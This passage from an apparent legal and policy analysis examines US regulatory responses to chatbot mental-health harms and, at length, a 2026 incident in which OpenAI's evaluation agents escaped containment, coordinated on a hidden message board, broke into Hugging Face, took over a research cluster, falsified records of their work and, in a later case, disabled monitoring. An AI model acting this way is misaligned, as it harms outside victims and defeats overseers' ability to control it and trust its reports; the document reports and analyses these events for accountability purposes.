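The hardest case is a general-purpose chatbot that many people use for therapy, although it is not sold for that. Under an FDA regulation, evidence of a product's intended use can include circumstances in which people use it, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose the maker neither labels nor advertises. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of mental health crises, so it knows about some of this use.

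OpenAI's marketing may matter as well. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way to manage health care. That would be stronger evidence than knowledge alone, although organizing medical records or preparing for an appointment differs from treating depression.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that people also use search engines, diaries and novels to cope with depression, and that the makers know it. If a maker's knowledge were enough to give the FDA authority, the agency could end up responsible for much of the software industry. *Loper Bright* requires courts to interpret the statute themselves, and a court would probably want a medical claim or a feature built for treatment. The FDA's power over an ordinary general chatbot is therefore unclear at best, which leaves a regulatory gap.

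The test also gives companies a poor incentive to avoid medical claims. A developer that runs trials and claims to treat depression must satisfy the FDA, while one that makes no claim can reach far more people in distress without review. Woebot Health closed its therapy app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. The app mostly used responses that people had written in advance, so its output was much easier to check than ChatGPT's.

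### State therapy and companion laws

States have begun to regulate the conversations directly. Their laws differ in how they decide which chatbots to cover.

| Law | Main requirement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it | State licensing department, up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, November 2025 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind people that they are not human | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
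| California, January 2026 | A similar protocol, plus break reminders for users the company knows are minors | Private suits for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

States wrote their licensing rules for human practitioners, which left a loophole that the Illinois law closes. A company can no longer offer an AI therapist in Illinois and argue that no unlicensed person is practicing. But the ban applies to providing, advertising or offering therapy, so the maker of a general assistant can raise the same defense as under FDA law.

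California's law is likely to cover more chatbots than New York's. It applies to a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. A general assistant that remembers earlier conversations may qualify even if its maker never calls it a companion. New York's definition depends more on whether the company designed the system to simulate a relationship.

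California also lets injured users sue, so enforcement does not depend on an agency's priorities, as Mills (2026) emphasizes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. These laws let an authority or court impose financial penalties or order a company to comply. As of early December 2026, none of the three states appears to have announced a major penalty.

Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology policy think tank, that legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The objection is reasonable against blanket bans, given the evidence of chatbots' benefits, but less persuasive against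 crisis protocols, which a company can design once and use in every state.

### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida used older law when it sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Its ten counts include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing of serious risks. The state does not have to classify ChatGPT as a medical device or prove that anyone practiced therapy without a license.

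The Florida Attorney General's complaint asserts no federal claims. It cites the federal children's privacy law only as evidence that collecting young children's data without parental consent is unfair under state law. This drafting helped keep the case in Florida's courts. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September.

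A Florida court can order OpenAI to change its conduct and pay damages, plus up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

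On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It wants the court to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and limit human-like features such as first-person language. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

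The request to stop false safety claims fits consumer law best, because a court can compare an advertisement with what the company knew. An order about first-person language would raise the First Amendment question that *Garcia* left open. Barring every minor would also exclude those who use ChatGPT safely. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

Eight more attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and in some cases encourages people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents about personal matters (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it already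 has protections for young users and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

The eight states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No court is known to have ordered any of these yet. Separate courts could issue conflicting rulings, but OpenAI may prefer one settlement to nine trials. Meta settled with nearly every state in August, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis nationwide, even if no court ever decides whether a chatbot is a product.

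## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose online platform hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. Unlike the state suits over ChatGPT's responses to users, this incident involved harm to a company that was not using the models involved.

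The attackers were autonomous agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without someone approving each step. OpenAI had not released the main model behind them and never planned to. The laws in the earlier cases mostly apply to things that reach the public, such as a phone call, a car on the road or an advertisement. For this attack, the authorities needed a law that covers a company's private experiments.

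### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. It had therefore left out some of the protections built into its public products.

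The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited, which the test's designers had not realized. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other during the attack were among those 198.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research studied what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag. According to the researchers, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program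 worked, not to steal answers.

That differs from OpenAI's first account, in July, which described the models as looking for test solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got the flag, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

### From the first message to the disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
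| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| July 8 | After repairs, the tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials and shares them |
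| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its models were responsible |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported.

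Some agents did not take part, including one that described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical." A different agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. No person in OpenAI's tests was in a position to give or refuse that permission.

### What the agents reached and who noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said that some agents had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

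OpenAI (2026) disclosed in late July that the agents also used four accounts at four other online services. On July 19 the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers, replaced credentials and hired outside specialists. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. The staff used an openly available model on their own computers instead.

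Hugging Face was also the first to notify any authority, telling law enforcement about the intrusion by July 16. The Decoder reported that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible. But Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack or who was running it, so investigators had no suspect.

Accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI says it learned from its July 19 security alert and then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI would seem to have supervised its agents better if it caught them itself than if it heard from the victim.

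OpenAI had earlier warnings. Staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

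### An investigation by invitation

Much of the evidence about the agents is public only because OpenAI chose to share it. No authority ordered the company to admit the METR and Redwood researchers, who spent six days at its offices and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

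OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which covered June 26 to July 13 and so left out the warnings in late May and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI's own cluster. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI had responded and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers said that, except where noted, the company had withheld nothing else important to their conclusions.

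Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that, while editing, they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls. They stood by their findings. Cruise had also commissioned the main investigation of its 2023 crash, but regulators could demand Cruise's records and take its cars off the road. No agency had comparable powers designed for overseeing tests like OpenAI's.

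### The federal hacking law

If a person had done what the agents did, the obvious charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the fall that if the words "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published accounts, they would "read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

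A company can commit a crime through its employees because courts attribute to it the acts and intentions of people working on its behalf. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test result, courts could have attributed both the unauthorized access and the intent to OpenAI. Software can also gain unauthorized access, but courts have no established rule for treating its reasoning as a company's intent. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its record. That would be damaging evidence against a human hacker, but no one at OpenAI is known to have read the record at the time.

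Justice Department policy is a further obstacle because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue such a charge under current law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI and cybersecurity, disagrees, at least about future cases. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents could cause one. After several incidents, a company that keeps running similar tests knows what may happen.

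Kajunju's argument helps to prove knowledge but doesn't fully prove intent. Knowing that agents might attack someone is closer to recklessness, and the statute requires intentional access. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a company that saw agents get out and then restarted the same test behind the same weak barriers, because it could hardly have expected a different result. In OpenAI's case, the best evidence of that kind is what staff saw in late May. But OpenAI made repairs before resuming the tests, and agents that reach the internet do not necessarily attack another company.

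Ohm's comparison is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for charging OpenAI under it. As of early December 2026, prosecutors were not known to have charged anyone over the incident.

The hacking law lets victims sue for their losses, but Hugging Face would face the same problem with intent. The law also bars suits over negligently designed software, and the most natural complaint against OpenAI, that it built a poor test environment, is close to that. An ordinary negligence suit under state law would avoid both obstacles. Hugging Face is not known to have filed one, and it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation.

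### Why California did not require a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, the law firm O'Melveny notes.

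On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a state legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, one of them concerning a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

| Statutory definition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
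| Unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, model weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No known injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Damage far below the statutory level |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | Open to argument |

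According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The statute mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so legislators had foreseen this type of conduct. But they required a report only when the harm was very large or someone was physically hurt. Losing control of a model is not enough by itself to require a report, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

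The deception category is the hardest for the state's position. It covers only deception that occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained some falsification.

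OpenAI could reasonably answer that the falsification the researchers saw was small in scale and aimed at a test score, far short of a catastrophe. Even so, the state's conclusion is less certain than Snow suggested. He spoke 16 days before the researchers published their findings about the altered records.

A later discovery may fit the category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

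The emergency office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An office that received a report of every minor intrusion would have trouble finding the serious ones. But the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents acting against their developer's wishes, and the severity test excluded it because the damage happened to be limited. A law that ties reporting to the damage done provides little warning before a disaster.

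SB 53 does have one provision for models that a company uses only internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains that large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The developer writes the summary and can submit it confidentially. These summaries could reveal a company's general concerns about a model, but they are not a quick way to learn about a particular attack.

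State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits, a means of shutting models down, and reports of some autonomous behavior that raised the risk of serious harm, even if the harm had not yet happened. Wiener is probably right that the bill offered a better chance of a report. But OpenAI would still have had to recognize what its staff were seeing in May, and a reporting deadline would not have helped with that.

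### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover advanced models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

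This would fix the most obvious weakness, because a developer would have to watch for attacks like the one on Hugging Face whether or not anyone was injured. But the proposed definition is narrow and would not cover the early signs that OpenAI missed. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster would not meet it because no third party was compromised, and a secret message board would not meet it until the agents used it to plan an attack on someone else.

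The request may also help OpenAI commercially, because it already has monitoring software and has promised to extend it, while a smaller competitor would have to build or buy its own. That is not a good reason to reject the idea, since a smaller company's agents could do the same damage. But legislators should not let the company that had the accident define which accidents count. The legislature's session ended ten days after the request, and lawmakers do not appear to have made the change.

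### The FTC inquiry

On September 30 a senior FTC official confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The official said the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony, including from METR. The official added that Chairman Andrew Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before July, but that the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent.

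Compulsory demands could fill some of the gaps in the voluntary investigation. The FTC could ask for records from late May, when OpenAI's staff saw the first signs, and for the unredacted material behind the published reports. However, including METR may make developers more reluctant to invite outside researchers if they expect the government to question those researchers afterward.

Ferguson suggested in September that if developers instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a hack, they should be liable for the harm. This fits his view that people remain responsible for what their tools do, and also his dissent in the Rytr case, where he objected to punishing a toolmaker for its customers' possible misuse. In July, OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, so no customer was responsible.

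Section 5 of the FTC Act suits the incident better than the hacking law in one respect, because the FTC does not have to prove intent. The agency could allege deception if OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading and likely to affect customers' decisions. A company choosing an AI supplier might well care whether that supplier can contain its models.

An unfairness case would concern the tests themselves. Hugging Face's customers could not reasonably have avoided an attack by agents they had never heard of. The FTC has long treated poor data security as an unfair practice, usually when a company failed to protect its own customers' information. Here the information belonged to another company's customers, but the statute refers to injury to consumers in general. It would be harder to show that the injury was substantial, because the agents accessed only five customer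 datasets. The FTC would also have to weigh the injury against the benefits of testing, which helps developers find dangerous abilities before they release a model.

Even if the FTC won, its basic remedy for a first violation would be an order to change OpenAI's practices, not a civil penalty. By early December, the FTC did not appear to have brought a case over the incident.

### California's complaint

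California was the first state known to sue over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16, his office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs of trouble for weeks, and told the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on websites and foreign government databases that held health information.

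The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The count does not show how serious the incidents were, because a "loss of control" could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

No general law required OpenAI to publish every incident, so the gap between 80 and 27 is also not illegal by itself. It would support a deception claim if OpenAI had led people to believe that its list was complete. The gap also helps explain why California wants a court involved. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

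### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the law's name, the state does not have to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor. To prove a fraudulent practice, it only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. The state can therefore compare what OpenAI said about isolation and monitoring with how it ran the July tests.

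This is probably the state's best ground. OpenAI has already admitted that its reasoning monitors were not running on the tests and that staff had seen forbidden internet access weeks earlier. The dispute will be about how OpenAI worded its assurances. The state could disprove a specific claim, such as that staff constantly monitored every test, much more easily than a general promise to take safety seriously.

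Public nuisance is a more ambitious theory. It covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and has traditionally applied to problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. California courts have applied it more broadly. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for removing lead paint from older homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing its dangers.

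Bonta argues that almost any computer connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. OpenAI could reply that entering particular companies' systems is a private injury to those companies, and that a possible future attack does not yet interfere with anyone's rights. The repeated incidents strengthen the state's argument, because a court is more likely to see a continuing hazard in 80 losses of control than in one. But in most of those incidents the agents may never have left OpenAI's systems, and the state will need the details it says OpenAI withheld.

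Neither theory requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone or that the incident was reportable under SB 53. Bonta's approach resembles the cases against Cruise and the robocaller Steve Kramer, in which authorities also avoided the most difficult question about the harm. Those authorities had specific rules on crash reports and caller ID, while California is relying on two very general rules.

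### What California wants and how OpenAI replied

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from those practices. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, about the value of the credits that the METR and Redwood researchers used in their investigation. But in deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. If one million people received the statement and only one defendant were liable, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though a judge can impose less.

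For public safety, the court orders matter more than the money. A judge could require stronger isolation, constant monitoring or regular reports, and could punish OpenAI for disobeying. But judges have little experience supervising AI experiments, so they would need outside experts. Any order would bind only OpenAI, and the techniques could change faster than the order.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation and the company's new safeguards, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general, Boone reported. Smalley (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI said it had notified affected organizations.

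Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models entered other organizations' systems, but that is a better argument for suing or regulating other developers too than for dismissing this case. After July, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and mandatory monitoring of its most capable models and put its largest planned training run on hold. These steps are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether the July tests were lawful.

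Bonta restated his case in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is not known to have responded in court by early December. California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December.

### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

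On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI that President Trump had announced earlier that month, demanded that companies immediately disclose incidents involving out-of-control AI. The demand was broader than SB 53's duty to report, but no federal statute appears to require companies to comply.

A president can create a task force and tell federal agencies to cooperate with it, but the government needs authority from a statute to impose a duty on private companies. A 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks on them within 72 hours. In July, Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the attack. The missing information was whose agents were responsible, and the 2022 law was not written to make an AI developer report attacks by its own models.

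There is a precedent for using an older law. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. The act gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The task force's demand is not known to rest on the same law.

The government can still apply pressure. Agencies can put disclosure terms in their contracts with AI companies, and the FTC can compel answers in its own inquiry. Companies may also comply to avoid stricter rules. But refusing the task force's request would not break any disclosure law, and companies that comply can decide for themselves what counts as an incident.

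The White House's other main arrangement would not have caught the problem either. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, so the review would not have covered it.

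### Proposals for reporting and shutdown powers

In May, before the attack, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked which incidents AI companies should have to report to the government immediately. After the attack, members of Congress asked OpenAI for records, with little success, Mission Local reported. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas, although congressional committees can. In August, a group of House members asked the Speaker for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to the Office of Representative Casar (2026).

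One bill would require AI companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, PYMNTS reported. These incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, so companies would have to report some incidents that cause no injuries or enormous losses. For the most serious threats, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

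Such a law would have made little difference to the report about the Hugging Face attack itself, because OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on July 20 and told the public the next day. But if OpenAI had treated the forbidden messages and internet access in late May as reportable under the bill, the Commerce Department would have heard about them by early June, about a month before the attack. That would have required the staff who saw the activity to recognize its importance and tell the people responsible for reports.

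Another proposal, which does not appear to have become law by early December, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a dangerous AI system shut down. This power would be comparable to the one the California DMV used to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road. A wrong order could interrupt services that many people depend on, so the law would need a clear definition of danger and a fast way to appeal.

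A shutdown power would also have helped little during the attack unless DHS knew which company to contact. On the weekend of July 11 and 12, agents were attacking Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could not identify their owner, and OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

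## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the seven incidents. The time to first action runs from the harm to the first public order, subpoena, lawsuit or rule change by a US authority. For the chatbots, it starts with Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024.

| Incident | First notice | Authorities involved | Legal ground | Time to first action | Sanction | Who bore the loss |
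|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Live market prices | SEC, CFTC, Justice Department | Price manipulation (Sarao) | About 5 weeks | About $39 million and a trading ban for Sarao | Investors whose trades stood |
| Epic sepsis model | Researchers at a customer hospital | FDA and ONC, neither against Epic | None used | None against Epic | None | Patients and hospital staff |
| Biden robocall | The woman whose number Kramer displayed | FCC, New Hampshire, other states, courts | Caller ID, robocall and voting laws | 16 days | $1 million from Lingo, $6 million fine that Kramer refuses to pay | Voters |
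| Arup fraud | Arup | Hong Kong police | None in the US | None in the US | None known | Arup |
| Cruise crash | Cruise, without mentioning the dragging | NHTSA, California DMV, CPUC, federal prosecutors | Vehicle safety, permit and reporting rules | 22 days | Suspension, recall, about $2.1 million in fines | The pedestrian, then Cruise and GM |
| Chatbots | Families and the press | FTC, nine states, courts | Product liability and consumer law | 19 months | None from an authority so far | Users and their families |
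| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | FBI, FTC, Alabama, California | Unfair competition, public nuisance (pending) | 44 days | None so far | Hugging Face and some customers |

The Hugging Face figure comes from Alabama. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state had issued OpenAI a subpoena by August 24, five weeks before California served its own. The table leaves out letters and announced reviews, which often came sooner. For instance, the SEC and CFTC announced a review on the day of the flash crash.

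The speed of the response depended little on how serious the harm was. The fake Biden call caused no physical injuries, but it led to an order in 16 days because the FCC already had rules for phone carriers. The FTC took 19 months after a 14-year-old's death to order chatbot companies to answer questions.

### Who tells the authorities

In six of the seven cases, authorities first heard of the harm from a victim, the company involved or other outsiders. The flash crash is the exception, because regulators could watch prices fall. But prices showed only that something was wrong, and the two agencies needed months to explain it using trading records and interviews.

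In the Hugging Face case, even the company running the agents learned of the incident late, and state officials then relied on press reports. An August 4 letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware for the basic facts.

Cruise is a partial exception, because it had a legal duty to report the crash and did so, but its report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A duty to report can speed up the first notice without ensuring that it is accurate.

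Divided authority explains little about how regulators learned of these incidents. A single AI agency would probably also have heard about the sepsis model from the Michigan researchers. The division did matter in the Cruise case, where NHTSA had the full video ten days before the California DMV did.

### General enforcers and gaps

The FTC and state attorneys general have been most active where no sector regulator's definitions clearly covered the incident. The FDA's power over a general-purpose chatbot is doubtful, and Florida relied on consumer and injury law when it became the first state to sue OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported. No sector regulator oversees a developer's private tests, so the legal pressure over Hugging Face has come from the FTC and the states.

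General enforcers can also negotiate before they sue. In September 2025, weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed chatbot harms to children with Sam Altman. *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Bonta found the company responsive. Fourteen months later, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

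The Epic sepsis model is an exception. The FDA's authority over it was uncertain for years, yet neither the FTC nor any attorney general is known to have acted against Epic. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies suggests that consumer law can apply to hospital software, but Epic's accuracy figures were harder to challenge than Pieces's, and patients could not tell when an alert was missing.

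The robocall is a different kind of exception because the FCC, a sector regulator, obtained the only penalty that anyone is known to have paid, while New Hampshire's criminal case ended in acquittal. General enforcers seem to fill a gap only when they also have a visible victim or a public claim to test.

### Penalties for what companies said

All of Cruise's fines were for what it told regulators or left out. Lingo paid because it vouched for a phone number it had not checked. California's suit against OpenAI also relies heavily on the company's own statements. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Citing this research is fair, but it may make other developers more cautious about publishing similar findings.

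A company's public statements are easier to prove than most other facts. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office claims personal knowledge of the company's public statements and relies on "information and belief" for other matters. Lawyers use this wording routinely, but it reflects a real difference in access to evidence. An outside authority can read an advertisement on the first day of an investigation, but it needs evidence from inside the company to show how a model was trained and tested.

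The flash crash fits this pattern less well. The court penalized Sarao for his orders, although spoof orders are themselves a false message to other traders. Knight Capital, the comparison case from 2012, is a clearer exception because the SEC fined it for missing controls and did not have to find a false statement.

Even for Cruise, the pattern holds only for fines, because the recall and part of the suspension concerned how the cars behaved. An authority that can only bring a case afterward has more reason to look for a false statement than an agency that can stop a product because of what it does.

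California's public nuisance claim could weaken the pattern further. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state blames the attack on poor security practices. If the state wins on that ground, a court will have held OpenAI responsible for how it ran its tests as well as how it described them.

### Rules written for the last incident

New rules often address the way the most recent harm happened. The SEC's trading pauses after the flash crash covered individual shares, the FCC's ruling on AI voices covers telephone calls, and OpenAI's proposed change to California law would cover attacks on other companies' systems.

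A rule prompted by one kind of incident can also cover others. The best example is the SEC's market access rule, which followed the 2010 flash crash. The SEC first used it against Knight, for a coding mistake unlike anything that happened in that crash. California's companion chatbot law may also apply to general assistants, though companion apps prompted much of the concern.

The Epic and Arup cases do not fit either. The federal disclosure rule that came closest to addressing Epic's model covered predictive tools in general, and the health department is removing that rule. The Arup fraud has not led to a new US rule protecting companies in Arup's position.

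Broad rules may be harder to keep because more companies have a reason to oppose them. The CFTC also withdrew its broad proposal on automated trading. But the market access rule survived, and three examples are too few to show a pattern.

### Landau and the value of redundancy

Shared authority is normal in the United States. The average law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Scholars disagree about whether this makes the public more or less safe.

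The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in 1969. He began with a flight on which the rudder was impaired but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are redundant, and he applied the same reasoning to government, where reformers usually treated overlap as waste. He wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).

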